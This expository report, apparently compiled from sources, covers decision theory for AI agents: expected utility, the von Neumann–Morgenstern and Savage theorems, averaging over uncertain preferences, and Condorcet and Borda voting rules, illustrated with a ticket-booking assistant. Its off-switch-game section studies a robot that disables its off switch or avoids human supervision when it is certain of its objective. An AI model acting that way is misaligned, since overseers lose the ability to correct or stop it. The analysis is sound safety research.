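# Action coherence in AI agents: when uncertainty about likelihoods and preferences still allows a single utility function

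## What does it mean for an agent's choices to fit one utility function?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent's choices fit with what it believes and wants. An agent is anything that can weigh options and act on one of them, usually a person but sometimes a firm or a computer program. Under the field's central rule, an agent picks the option with the highest expected utility. To calculate an option's expected utility, the agent gives each possible outcome a number for how good it is, multiplies that number by the outcome's probability, and adds up the results.

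Economists, philosophers and AI researchers also use the rule in reverse, to describe an agent from its choices. They ask whether there is one set of numbers under which every choice is the best option. "Action coherence" has no standard definition. In this report, an agent has action coherence when all of its choices maximise the expectation of one fixed utility function, with likelihoods that change only with evidence. Likelihoods are the probabilities that the agent gives to states of the world, such as rain tomorrow.

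For example, an AI assistant might have to book a plane, train or coach for a user who has a meeting in another city. Its goal is to book whichever she ranks highest, but she has never told it how she ranks the three. AI researchers call this kind of situation an assistance game, and Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) study it in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*. The machine's only objective is to satisfy a human's preferences, which it is unsure of at first and learns about from what the human does.

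### Rankings and strength of preference

A preference is a comparison. The user weakly prefers the plane to the train if she thinks the plane is at least as good. If she also thinks the train is at least as good as the plane, she is indifferent; otherwise, her preference is strict. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that explains a choice, while a view popular among economists equates it with the choice itself or the disposition to make it. A program that must book a ticket will always show a preference in the second sense, even if it makes no judgement about which ticket is better. Researchers can also ask models what they prefer, and *Utility Engineering* (2025), a study of language models' values, relies mainly on these stated preferences.

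A ranking orders outcomes from best to worst but doesn't show how much better one is than the next. Any numbers can represent it as long as better outcomes get higher numbers, so the averages of those numbers can't be used to compare uncertain options. In the encyclopedia's example, one option offers an even chance of outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and another an even chance of outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first option looks better. Replacing the 5 with a 10 keeps the four outcomes in the same order but raises the second average to 5, which makes the second option look better.

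Choices among guaranteed outcomes don't show how strong a preference is, so decision theorists use lotteries. A lottery is any option that yields different outcomes with stated probabilities, so a flight on a foggy morning counts as one. Lotteries can have other lotteries as prizes. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) gives an example with three outcomes, in which a 60% chance of playing the lottery (0.7, 0.3, 0) and a 40% chance of playing (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) are equivalent to the single lottery (0.5, 0.3, 0.2).

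The philosopher Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, used lotteries to measure how strongly people prefer one outcome to another. Suppose the user ranks the plane first, the train second and the coach last. She can choose either a train ticket for certain or a draw that gives her the plane with some probability and the coach otherwise. As the probability of the plane rises, she reaches a point where she no longer minds which she gets. If that happens at three quarters, and the coach has a utility of 0 and the plane 1, then the train has a utility of 3/4, which is also the average utility of the draw. Another user with the same ranking might stop minding at one tenth, which would mean that for her the train is hardly better than the coach.

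The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. If the coach is assigned 1 and the plane 5, the train gets 4, and the agent's choices stay the same. If a function u fits an agent's preferences over lotteries, then so does a·u + b for any positive a and any b, and no other function does. Utility is therefore unique up to its scale and zero point, much like temperature. Thoma points out in *Decision Theory* that "twice as much utility" therefore has no fixed meaning, whereas ratios of differences are the same on every scale. The step from coach to train is three times the step from train to plane, whether the numbers run from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 5. Two people's utilities do not share a scale either. Both users might be indifferent between the train and a lottery with a three-quarters chance of the plane and otherwise the coach, even if one cares enormously how she travels and the other hardly cares.

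### Expected utility

For choices whose results depend on how the world turns out, the formula is

EU(f) = Σ p(s)·u(f(s))

Here f is an option and s runs over the states of the world, which are the ways things outside the agent's control might turn out. The likelihood of state s is p(s), the outcome of f in that state is f(s), and the utility of that outcome is u(f(s)). An expected-utility maximiser always picks an option for which this sum is highest.

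Suppose the assistant knows that its user's utilities are 1 for the plane, 0.75 for the train and 0 for the coach. Fog may close the airport, in which case the airline puts its passengers on a coach. If the likelihood of this is 0.1, booking the plane has an expected utility of 0.9·1 + 0.1·0 = 0.9, which is higher than the train's 0.75. The plane is the better choice when the likelihood is below 0.25, and the train is better when it is above. At 0.4, for example, the plane's expected utility is only 0.6.

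The assistant doesn't need to calculate expected utility. Thoma distinguishes between an agent using expected utility to guide its own deliberation and someone else using it as a standard to judge the result. An agent that follows a rule of thumb can still meet that standard.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

In 1944, von Neumann and Morgenstern gave a reason to average utilities rather than, say, look only at the worst case. They started from preferences over lotteries and showed that an average can reproduce those preferences if and only if they satisfy four conditions, or axioms.

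Completeness means that the agent can compare any two lotteries. Given a plane ticket and a train ticket, for example, it either prefers one or considers them equally good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, it is doubtful that this is a reasonable requirement for very different things, such as two more people learning to read and two more people living to sixty. Many philosophers think rationality does not require completeness. Most decision theorists instead require that an agent could fill in the missing comparisons without violating the other conditions.

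Transitivity requires that if an agent considers the plane at least as good as the train, and the train at least as good as the coach, it also considers the plane at least as good as the coach. An agent can violate this by judging each pair on a different feature. It might prefer the plane to the train for speed, the train to the coach for comfort, and the coach to the plane for price. One standard objection to such circular preferences is that a trader could repeatedly charge the agent for a series of swaps that returns it to the option it started with.

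Independence concerns lotteries that share a part. Suppose the user prefers the plane to the train, and then learns there is an even chance that the meeting will be cancelled and she will stay at home. She should still prefer "plane or home" to "train or home", since the chance of staying at home is the same in both.

Continuity means that no outcome is so good or so bad that probabilities stop mattering. If the train ranks between the plane and the coach, some mixture of plane and coach is exactly as good as the train, as in the measurement above. Many people would say they would accept no chance of death for ten dollars, which would violate continuity, but the encyclopedia replies that the same people would risk crossing a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill. Benavoli and colleagues would deliberately give up continuity in one case. They want an instruction to shut down to outweigh any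 amount of success at the machine's task, so they use utilities with strict layers of priority.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function whose expectation they maximise, and that this function is unique up to scale and zero point. Li has since written out the proof in Lean 4, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Because the theorem runs in both directions, a single clear violation of one axiom is enough to rule out every utility function. The best-known violation is a pair of choices that the French economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia gives, the organisers draw one of a hundred numbered tickets:

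| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $0 | $2500 | $2400 |
| L2 | $2400 | $2400 | $2400 |
| L3 | $0 | $2500 | $0 |
| L4 | $2400 | $2400 | $0 |

Many people strictly prefer L2 to L1, because they want the certain $2400, and also L3 to L4, because they may win nothing either way and the larger prize seems worth a slightly greater risk. No utility function fits both preferences. If L2 has the higher expected utility in the first pair, then u(2400) > 0.01·u(0) + 0.33·u(2500) + 0.66·u(2400), and subtracting the last term from both sides leaves 0.34·u(2400) > 0.01·u(0) + 0.33·u(2500). The preference for L3 over L4 gives the same inequality reversed. Together, the two preferences violate independence, because the last column is identical within each pair, and without it L1 is the same lottery as L3, and L2 the same as L4. Decision theorists disagree on whether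 people who choose this way are making a mistake, but they agree that these choices do not maximise expected utility, at least while the outcomes are just sums of money.

### Savage's theorem

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given, but the assistant isn't told the chance of fog. Pawitan and Lee (2021), in *On rereading Savage*, describe two lines of work that the statistician Leonard Savage brought together in his 1954 book. In the first, Ramsey and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti measured value in money and inferred probabilities from bets. Suppose John names a price for a bet that pays $100 if some event occurs, and Patrick then decides which of them buys the bet and which sells it. If John thinks the event has a chance of one quarter, any price other than $25 lets Patrick choose the side that gives John a bad deal. In the second, von Neumann and Morgenstern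 started from known probabilities and derived utilities. Savage derived both probabilities and utilities from preferences alone.

In Savage's theory, an agent chooses between acts, each of which assigns an outcome to every state of the world. We can infer which of two events the agent thinks is more likely by offering the same prize for either one. Suppose an assistant can get its user a hotel night if fog closes the airport, or the same hotel night if a strike stops the trains. If it strictly prefers the first, it treats the fog closure as more likely than the strike. Savage showed that, given enough such comparisons and a sufficient variety of acts and states, preferences that satisfy his axioms determine exactly one probability function over the states. They also determine a utility function over outcomes, unique up to scale and zero point, and the agent prefers acts with higher expected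 utility under these two functions.

Inferring likelihoods from bets depends on several of those axioms. Swapping the hotel night for a dinner must not change which event the assistant would rather bet on. The assistant's choices must also satisfy the counterpart of independence, which Savage called the sure-thing principle. In Pawitan and Lee's example of a three-horse race, someone who would rather win $100 on horse A than on horse B should keep that preference when both bets also pay $100 if horse C wins. Finally, the ranking of outcomes must not depend on the state. A hotel night is worth more to a traveller stranded by fog than to one safely at home, so a preference for the fog bet might reflect the value of a bed on a foggy night more than the chance of fog.

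Thoma notes that Savage's framework also includes, for each outcome, an act that brings about that outcome in every state, and it requires the agent to have preferences about all of these acts. One of them must make the agent very happy even if the apocalypse comes tomorrow. Benavoli and colleagues do not assume that values are independent of states. Their machine learns a value for whole acts from a human's choices, and that value may not split neatly into a likelihood and a utility.

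### What action coherence requires

The working definition takes its utilities and likelihoods from Savage and adds a requirement that the utility function stay fixed over time while the likelihoods change only with evidence. Suppose the assistant, which still takes its user's utilities to be those above, books the plane on Monday and the train for an identical journey on Tuesday. If a forecast of fog arrived in between, the assistant's likelihoods changed with the evidence and the two bookings fit one utility function. If no new evidence arrived, they fit only if the two tickets tied for the highest expected utility. Without this requirement, an observer could fit any record of choices by changing the utility function or the likelihoods between bookings.

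The description of the outcomes has to stay fixed too. Thoma illustrates the problem with an agent who prefers b to a, c to b, and a to c. Splitting a into "a when b is the alternative" and "a when c is the alternative" removes the circle. The philosopher John Broome would treat two outcomes as distinct only if a rational agent could prefer one to the other. James Dreier would distinguish them only if the agent actually has a strict preference between them in some circumstances. For the booking assistant, a seat on the same plane at the same price is the same outcome, whatever else was on sale.

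The definition doesn't describe what goes on inside the agent. Some theorists, whom Thoma calls realists, hold that utility measures something in the agent's mind, such as the strength of a desire. Constructivists treat it as a convenient summary of preferences that happen to obey the axioms, which is all that action coherence requires.

"Coherent" had a technical use in statistics long before AI researchers took it up. De Finetti applied it to probabilities, and others applied it to actions and decisions. Buehler's *Coherent Preferences* (1976) extended it to preferences, calling a set of preferences incoherent if reversing some of them would raise the agent's utility whatever happens, as when a collection of bets guarantees a loss. For several kinds of problem, Buehler showed that coherent preferences are those that some probability measure could have produced, but he gave no single definition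 of coherence for all of them. Writers on AI safety tend to use the word in a similar way. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, coherence is what an agent needs to avoid defeating its own purposes. Another essay, *There are no coherence theorems*, objects to conflating results like von Neumann and Morgenstern's, which are pure mathematics about preferences that obey certain axioms, with the claim that an agent loses out by breaking those axioms. That claim needs further assumptions, which may be false. Action coherence in the working sense is a description of an agent's choices, and it leaves open whether the agent does better by being coherent.

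### Uncertainty about states, likelihoods and rankings

An agent can be unsure about several things at once, but the expected-utility formula has an obvious place only for uncertainty about which state is the true one. For example, the assistant does not know whether there will be fog, and the likelihoods in the formula express that uncertainty.

Now suppose the airport is new and has no weather records. One method of estimating the chance of fog gives 5%, another gives 40%, and the assistant has no good reason to trust either over the other, so it is uncertain which likelihoods are right. With the utilities above, the plane is the better booking if the chance is 5% and the train is better if it is 40%.

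The assistant may know for certain that the sky will be clear and still be unsure which ranking is right, because it doesn't know whether its user would rather fly or take the train. A plausible ranking is one that the assistant thinks may be hers, and the assistant's credence in that ranking is the probability it gives to that ranking being the right one to act on. LSE's *what ought to be our response to moral uncertainty* (2023), a blog post on ethics, draws a similar contrast between an agent having too little evidence to put precise probabilities on outcomes and having too little experience to put a definite value on them. According to the post, decision theories often treat the two differently.

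An observer's uncertainty about the agent is separate from the agent's own uncertainty. A researcher who reads the assistant's booking records may be unsure what it was trying to achieve or how likely it thought fog was, but those doubts don't enter the assistant's calculation. The assistant might be certain of its user's ranking while the researcher has no idea what it is, or the researcher might know exactly which rankings the assistant is hesitating between.

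The assistant's goal is to serve its user's ranking, so its doubt about her preferences is doubt about the ranking it acts on. This is easy to confuse with an observer's doubt about someone else's preferences, because the assistant is also observing its user. An airline's pricing software might also try to work out whether she prefers planes to trains, but its goal is to sell seats, so it treats her taste as another fact about the world, like the weather. The assistant could do the same by adding "the user ranks the plane first" to its list of states, but the formula would then require a utility for each ticket in each of those states, on a common scale, rather than just a ranking.

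## Can an agent be unsure what it prefers and still maximise one utility function?

An agent can be unsure what it prefers and still have action coherence, as long as it measures all the plausible utility functions on one scale. Suppose the booking assistant has narrowed its user's preferences down to two utility functions. Under u1, the plane has a utility of 10 and the coach 0, and under u2 the reverse. The assistant has a credence of 0.6 in u1 and 0.4 in u2. It can work out each ticket's expected utility under each function, then average the two results using its credences as weights. *On the Foundations of Expected Expected Utility* (Boutilier, 2003) discusses this double average as a way for a program to make decisions for a user whose utility function it doesn't know exactly.

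### Averaging over utility functions

Write c_i for the agent's credence in the utility function u_i, and EU_i(f) for the expected utility of option f under that function. Then

Σ_i c_i·EU_i(f) = Σ_i c_i·Σ_s p(s)·u_i(f(s))

= Σ_s p(s)·ū(f(s)), where ū = Σ_i c_i·u_i

The second line adds up the same terms in a different order, so the agent chooses exactly as it would if it were certain that ū was the right utility function.

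In the example, the plane has a utility of 0.6·10 + 0.4·0 = 6 under ū and the coach has 0.6·0 + 0.4·10 = 4, so the assistant books the plane. If there is a 0.1 chance that fog puts the plane's passengers on a coach, booking the plane has an expected utility of 9 under u1 and 1 under u2, and their weighted average is 0.6·9 + 0.4·1 = 5.8. Using ū from the start gives the same answer, 0.9·6 + 0.1·4 = 5.8.

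The reordering works only if the likelihoods are the same under every u_i. For example, it would fail if the assistant thought fog was more likely in the case where its user loves flying. *Uncertain preferences in rational decision* (2020), a philosophy paper, argues that uncertainty about preferences should play the same role in decisions as uncertainty about facts. Its formula also leaves out any dependence between the two.

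The averaged function may not match any of the plausible ones. Suppose a train ticket has a utility of 7 under both u1 and u2, so it averages 7, compared with 6 for the plane and 4 for the coach. The assistant books the train, even though it is certain that the train isn't her favourite. If it acted only on the more probable function, it would book the plane. *Uncertain preferences in rational decision* gives a similar reason for not always acting on the most likely preference. In its example, Katherine is unsure whether she wants another child. Even if she probably does, not having one could be the better choice if her desire for a child would be slight but her opposition would be strong.

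### Why the scale matters

Tripling u2 gives the coach 30 and leaves the plane at 0. u2 still represents the same preferences, including those over lotteries. But the coach now averages 12 and the plane 6, so the assistant books the coach. Any factor above 1.5 would change the booking.

The zero points don't matter, because adding 100 to both of u2's values raises both tickets' averages by 40 and leaves the gap between them the same. The assistant therefore only has to compare the size of the plane's advantage over the coach under u1 with the size of the coach's advantage over the plane under u2.

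An agent can be coherent without a good reason for the factor it uses. If the assistant picks a factor arbitrarily and never changes it, its choices still maximise one utility function. But another assistant with the same credences could pick a different factor and book a different ticket, and neither could justify its choice.

Changing the factor from one decision to the next can destroy coherence. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons*, a paper about uncertainty between moral theories, describes a proposal by the philosopher Ted Lockhart that resets the scale for each decision, using the best and worst options available under each theory. Suppose the assistant always gives the best ticket on sale a 1 and the worst a 0. With all three tickets on sale, the plane averages 0.6, the train 0.7 and the coach 0.4, so it books the train. If the coach sells out, the plane averages 0.6 and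 the train 0.4, so the assistant switches to the plane, even though it wasn't going to book the coach. A fixed utility function could fit both bookings only if it gave the plane and train equal utility.

### Is there a common scale?

Philosophers have mostly debated this question about moral theories, each of which can have its own utility function. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) present the most general case against a common scale, the arbitrary unit argument. Each theory's utility function is unique only up to its scale and zero point, so if a theory's values consist only of how it ranks uncertain prospects, units from different theories can't be compared in size. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* likens averaging utilities across theories to averaging inches with degrees Celsius. The paper also imagines one theory that values only happiness and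 another that values only virtue, where neither theory provides a way to weigh happiness against virtue.

Even a unit that seems natural can have extreme results. MacAskill and colleagues cite Brian Hedden's case of an agent that is unsure whether to maximise the total or the average happiness of a population. A policy would increase the population from 6 billion to 24 billion but halve average happiness. If a unit of total happiness counts the same as a unit of average happiness, the agent should adopt the policy unless it is over 99.9999999916% confident that the average is what matters.

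MacAskill and colleagues reply that such cases show, at most, that some theories can't be compared. Other comparisons seem easy. For example, two theories might agree entirely about humans, while only one also gives value to animals. It is natural to give a human life the same value on both. If 100 humans have a value of 100 and an animal is worth half a human, adding 800 animals leaves the total at 100 on the humans-only theory and raises it to 500 on the other. A rule that gave both theories the same maximum of 100 would cut the value of the 100 humans to 20 on the theory that values animals, although the two theories agree about humans.

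They also defend the idea of an "amplified" theory, which has the same ranking as another theory and the same ratios between differences in value, but larger differences. Their example is Sophie, who used to value the welfare of her family and friends above that of strangers and now values everyone's welfare equally. She might have concluded that her relationships add no special value, which lowers her family to the level of strangers, or that she should treat everyone as family, which raises strangers to the level of her family. She would rank her options the same way in both cases, but more would be at stake in the second.

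The two sides disagree mainly about whether u2 and its tripled version are different hypotheses about the user. If amplified theories make sense, they are, and the assistant can look for evidence about which is right. Someone who thinks a utility function only summarises preferences over lotteries will say they are the same hypothesis written in different numbers.

For theories that can't be compared, MacAskill and colleagues propose rescaling them so that their values have the same variance across the options, to give each theory equal influence. Tripling u2 then has no effect, because the rescaling undoes it. If the plane and coach are the only options, the assistant books the plane. To stay coherent, it would have to calculate the variance over a fixed list of options rather than over whichever tickets were on sale.

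The assistant has an easier problem than a moral philosopher, since both of its utility functions describe the same person. *Uncertain preferences in rational decision* suggests that someone who is unsure whether she prefers an option greatly or only slightly already has one underlying scale in mind. Another method, which *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* attributes to the philosopher Jacob Ross, is to use a difference that isn't in dispute as the unit. Money might provide that unit here. Suppose that $50 matters equally to the user whichever function is right, and that she values the plane $100 more than the coach under u1, but the coach $300 more than the plane under u2. On that scale the tripled version of u2 is correct, and the assistant should book the coach.

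Watching which tickets she chooses won't necessarily reveal this information. When the robot studied by Benavoli and colleagues learns from error-free comparisons between pairs of options, many utility functions with different spacing fit those comparisons equally well. The spacing in the robot's estimate therefore depends on the assumptions it started with.

*The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* favours a different approach, which drops separate theories and has the agent assign credences directly to how good each option really is. Riedener (2015), in *Maximising expected value under axiological uncertainty*, gives axioms for averaging across theories of value, using results about utilities that can differ between states of the world. Dietrich and Jabarian, in *Decision under normative uncertainty*, point out that being unsure about value has the same mathematical form as not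 knowing which person one will turn out to be. Agreeing on a scale may not settle what to average. *Expected Value Under Normative Uncertainty* starts from values that are already more than rankings and still distinguishes four theories, which differ in their attitudes to risk.

People on AI forums have argued both sides less formally. Some say that nobody can add up utilities from different functions, so an agent has to pick one and risk being wrong. Others treat the right utility function as one more unknown fact about the world. They accept that credences alone don't determine how to weigh the functions against each other, and think the weights must come from the same moral reasoning that produced the functions.

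### How learning can look like a reversal

Suppose the assistant books the plane on Monday, using the original u1 and u2. That evening its user messages it to ask for the coach next time. The assistant thinks she would send this message with probability 0.9 if u2 is right and 0.1 if u1 is right, since she might be joking or thinking of a different trip. Its credence in u2 rises from 0.4 to 0.36/(0.36 + 0.06), or about 0.86. The coach now averages about 8.6 and the plane 1.4, so on Tuesday the assistant books the coach for an identical journey.

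Although ū has changed, the assistant has followed one plan throughout, which was to book the plane unless it heard that she would rather take the coach. An observer who missed the message sees only that the assistant chose the plane over the coach and then the coach over the plane, which looks like a change of utility function.

The fixed utility function depends on both the ticket and the user's taste, giving 10 to a plane ticket for a user who prefers flying and 0 to a plane ticket for a user who prefers the coach. Only the assistant's credences about her taste changed, in response to evidence, as action coherence requires. This way of describing outcomes also passes Broome's test, because a rational assistant could prefer giving a plane ticket to someone who wants one over giving it to someone who doesn't.

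If the assistant can't learn anything more, being unsure between u1 and u2 leads to the same choices as being certain of ū. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) makes this point about reward functions, which AI researchers use to specify a machine's objective. A machine can replace its uncertainty about the reward function with the average only if it can't find out more about the right one.

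Suppose instead that the assistant can ask its user which ticket she prefers before Monday's booking, and that she will answer correctly. Without asking, it can get an expected utility of at most 6. If it asks, it will book the ticket she prefers and get 10 in either case, so asking raises its expected utility by 4. An assistant that was certain of ū would have no reason to ask.

### The off-switch game

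Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this reasoning to study whether a machine would let a person switch it off. Their game is an assistance game between a human and a robot. The robot, which moves first, is considering an action that would give the human a utility of U_a, but it doesn't know what U_a is. It can:

- act immediately, for example by disabling its off switch so that she can't intervene;
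- tell her what it wants to do and wait, after which she either lets it go ahead or switches it off; or
- switch itself off, which has a utility of 0.

A rational human lets the robot go ahead if U_a is positive and switches it off if U_a is negative. Waiting therefore gives the robot the better of U_a and 0, whatever U_a turns out to be. Its gain over the best alternative is

Δ = E[max(U_a, 0)] − max(E[U_a], 0)

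where E stands for the average over the robot's beliefs about U_a. This gain is never negative, and it is above zero whenever the robot thinks that U_a could be positive and could be negative.

The booking assistant faces the same choice if its user already has a coach ticket and the assistant is considering whether to swap it for a plane ticket. Compared with keeping the coach ticket, the swap has a utility of +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Swapping immediately has an expected utility of 2, and doing nothing has 0. Waiting for the user to decide has an expected utility of 0.6·10 = 6, which is 4 more than swapping immediately and equals the value of her answer in the earlier example.

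The assistant doesn't need a common scale to decide whether to wait, as long as she never makes a mistake. Waiting gets her the plane if u1 is right and the coach if u2 is right, so no other move does better under either function. Tripling u2 increases the gain from 4 to 6 but doesn't change the decision.

#### When the human makes mistakes

The argument depends on the human's decision being evidence about what she wants. If she pressed the switch at random, waiting would mix the results of acting and switching off, and the robot could do at least as well by choosing between them itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. Offering the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible, because the car's task is clear and the toddler is unlikely to understand any problem that arises.

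Suppose the assistant's user makes the wrong decision with probability e, whichever function is right. Waiting then has an expected utility of 6 − 10e, which beats swapping immediately if e is below 0.4. Since the possible gain and loss are equal here, the assistant should wait as long as the user is less likely to be wrong about the tickets than the assistant is to be wrong about her preferences. If its credence in u1 rose to 0.95, it would stop waiting for a user who made mistakes 10% of the time. The scale of u2 also matters, because if u2 were tripled, waiting would be the best choice only if she made mistakes less than a third of the time.

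Later papers reworked the game. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) modelled the robot's uncertainty by having chance select the action's utility at the start. Benavoli and colleagues criticise this version because its irrational human always chooses what is worst for her and its robot doesn't learn her preferences. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) and their own paper from December 2025, the human first sends the robot a set of comparisons between options. The robot estimates her utilities from these comparisons, then decides whether to carry out a new option, keep the existing one or defer to her.

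In the December paper's main model, the human compares each option's utility plus some random error, so she is most likely to make mistakes when two options are close in value. Benavoli and colleagues prove the following results:

| | Human never makes mistakes | Human sometimes makes mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Robot is certain of her utilities | Deferring is as good as the best alternative | Deferring is never the best choice |
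| Robot is uncertain of her utilities | Deferring is always a best choice | Deferring is best only if its expected utility is at least as high as the alternatives' |

So if the human sometimes makes mistakes, the robot has to be uncertain to defer to her, but uncertainty doesn't guarantee that it will. The results in the top row hold whether or not the robot's estimate is correct, so a robot that is certain but has misunderstood what she wants will avoid her supervision just as it would if it were right. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that designers shouldn't give a robot a model that makes a single prediction of human utility with no measure of uncertainty.

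They checked this in 1,000 simulations, each with a randomly generated utility function and 30 comparisons that included errors. A robot that used only its single best estimate of the utilities never deferred. Three other robots tracked their uncertainty, using approximations of different quality, and made similar decisions.

Deferring can also lower utility, for example by taking up the human's time. Benavoli and colleagues show that, however small this loss is, a robot that is certain of the human's utilities never defers, even if the human never makes mistakes. An uncertain robot defers to an error-free human only if the expected benefit is at least as large as the loss. In the ticket example, if an interruption would lower the user's utility by less than 4 units, the assistant should ask her. The human's apparent error rate may also depend on how the robot collects its data, since a rational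 person can look error-prone when forced to choose between options she can't compare.

Another objection, which Benavoli and colleagues attribute to Garber and colleagues, is that the human and the machine may have different beliefs about the state of the world. The assistant might have seen a fog forecast that its user hasn't. If she then approves the plane, this shows that she would like to fly but isn't good evidence that the plane is the better booking. Benavoli and colleagues accept that such differences undermine the guarantees in both their paper and the original game.

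## What if the agent knows only rankings, with no strengths of preference?

Averaging over utility functions works only if each function represents how strong a preference is. Suppose instead that the booking assistant's user has told it which tickets she prefers to others, but not how strongly. The assistant has inferred several plausible rankings of the plane, the train and the coach from her remarks, and it has a credence in each. Since rankings alone aren't enough to choose between uncertain options, suppose also that there is no chance of fog, so every ticket has a certain outcome.

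Some moral theories may only rank options. MacAskill and colleagues give the example of Kant's ethics, in which murder is worse than lying and lying is worse than failing to help someone in need. They don't think it makes sense to ask which gap is larger. For such theories, they borrow from voting theory, treating each moral theory as a voter whose vote is weighted by the agent's credence in it. Nehring (2023), in *Impartial Ordinalism*, does the same for a single decision-maker who is unsure about future preferences and knows only their order. Nehring sees combining these rankings as a question of rational choice rather than of ethics or politics.

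### The Condorcet cycle

The simplest way to count the votes is by majority. The assistant prefers one ticket to another if its credence that the user ranks them in that order is more than half. The Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, discovered that majorities can run in a circle, as they do here:

| Credence | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | plane | train | coach |
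| 1/3 | train | coach | plane |
| 1/3 | coach | plane | train |

Two of the three rankings put the plane above the train, so the assistant's credence that its user prefers the plane to the train is two thirds. By the same reasoning, its credence is also two thirds that she prefers the train to the coach, and that she prefers the coach to the plane.

When only two tickets are on sale at a time, the assistant will book the plane over the train, the train over the coach and the coach over the plane. These choices violate transitivity, so no utility function fits all three choices. Each plausible ranking is transitive, and the cycle appears only when the assistant combines them. When all three tickets are on sale, majority voting doesn't select any of them, because whichever ticket the assistant chooses, there is another that it thinks she would probably have preferred.

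The majorities can form a circle even when the credences are unequal. MacAskill and colleagues describe a manager, Jason, who is choosing among three job applicants and is unsure which of three moral views should guide him. The views rank the applicants in the same rotating pattern, and his credences in them are 30%, 30% and 40%. The majorities in the circle are then 70%, 60% and 70%.

### Agreement that rules out a cycle

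If one ranking has more than half of the credence, there can't be a cycle. Suppose the assistant has a credence of 0.55 in plane > train > coach. Every comparison in that ranking then has a majority of the credence, however the assistant divides the other 0.45, so its choices follow that ranking.

The economist Duncan Black found a less demanding condition in 1948. The tickets can be placed on a line in order of price, from coach to train to plane. A ranking is single-peaked if the tickets get worse in either direction away from the favourite. A user who is only trading off price against speed is likely to have a ranking like this. Four of the six possible rankings are single-peaked, those that don't put the train last. The Condorcet cycle needs one of the other two, coach > plane > train, in which the user likes the cheapest ticket best and the most expensive one second.

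Single-peaked rankings can't produce a cycle here. If the train has a majority over both of the other tickets, it wins and there is no cycle. Otherwise, leaving exact ties aside, one of the other tickets has a majority over the train. If it is the plane, then more than half of the credence is on rankings with the plane above the train. Since the train is never last, all of those rankings must be plane > train > coach. That ranking therefore has more than half of the credence, which rules out a cycle. The same reasoning applies to the coach.

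Black's result also covers longer lines. Starting from one end, the assistant adds up its credence that each ticket is the user's favourite. The ticket at which the total passes one half has a majority over every other ticket. If the credences are 0.3 for the coach, 0.3 for the train and 0.4 for the plane, the total passes one half at the train. The train has a majority of 0.6 over the plane and 0.7 over the coach, even though the plane is the most likely favourite.

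The economist Amartya Sen generalised this in 1966 with a condition called value restriction. Among any three options, there must be one that no plausible ranking puts first, one that none puts in the middle, or one that none puts last. Suppose the user either loves flying or is afraid of it, so the plane is always first or last. These rankings needn't be single-peaked on any line, because each ticket may come last in one of them. But the plane has a majority over both other tickets if she probably loves flying, and loses to both if she probably doesn't. Either way, the plane can't be part of a circle, and the other two tickets can't form one by themselves. Value restriction fails in the Condorcet cycle because every ticket appears once in each position.

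Under any of these conditions, the majorities form a ranking, and some utility function will fit the assistant's choices among guaranteed tickets.

### A credence threshold

The assistant could also avoid cycles by ignoring narrow majorities. If an agent with m options acts on a preference only when its credence in that preference is above (m − 1)/m, the preferences it acts on can never form a cycle.

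To prove this, suppose they formed a circle of k options, where k is at most m. The circle has k steps, such as "the plane is above the train". The agent's credence that the right ranking lacks any given step is less than 1/m, so its credence that the right ranking lacks at least one of the k steps is less than k/m, which is at most 1. The agent must therefore have some credence in a ranking that has every step. That ranking would contain the whole circle, which no ranking can do.

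With three tickets the threshold is two thirds. A lower threshold wouldn't work, because every step in the Condorcet cycle has a credence of exactly two thirds. With m options the threshold can't be lower than (m − 1)/m, because m rankings in a rotating pattern, each with a credence of 1/m, produce a cycle in which every step has exactly that credence. Ten options need a threshold of 90%, and a hundred need 99%. The count has to include every option the agent might face, because a cycle can build up over several separate choices.

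Any fixed threshold below certainty allows cycles once there are enough options. In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson (2022) notes that requiring a large majority makes cycles rarer but doesn't eliminate them. At an 80% threshold, for example, six options are enough for a cycle, because the rotating pattern then gives each step a credence of about 83%. Only a threshold of certainty is safe for any number of options, which means acting only on full agreement.

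An agent that avoids circles can still lack a ranking. In the Condorcet example, the assistant's credence that one ticket is better than another is never above two thirds, so it has no preference between any two tickets and its preferences are incomplete. Its preferences can also be intransitive. Suppose its credences are 0.4 in plane > train > coach and 0.3 in each of the other two rankings. Its credence is then 0.7 that the plane is better than the train and 0.7 that the train is better than the coach, so it acts on both preferences. But its credence that the plane is better than the coach is only 0.4. The rule leaves it free to book either ticket, and if it ever books the coach over the plane, its choices no longer fit one utility function.

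### The Borda rule

Jean-Charles de Borda proposed scoring options by their positions in the rankings instead of by majorities. A ticket's score in a ranking is the number of tickets below it minus the number above it. The assistant multiplies each score by its credence in that ranking, adds up the results and books the ticket with the highest total. If there are no ties in the rankings, counting only the tickets below leads to the same choice.

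Suppose that it has a credence of 0.6 in plane > train > coach and 0.4 in train > coach > plane:

| Ticket | Score in plane > train > coach | Score in train > coach > plane | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plane | 2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Train | 1 | 2 | 1.4 |
| Coach | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |

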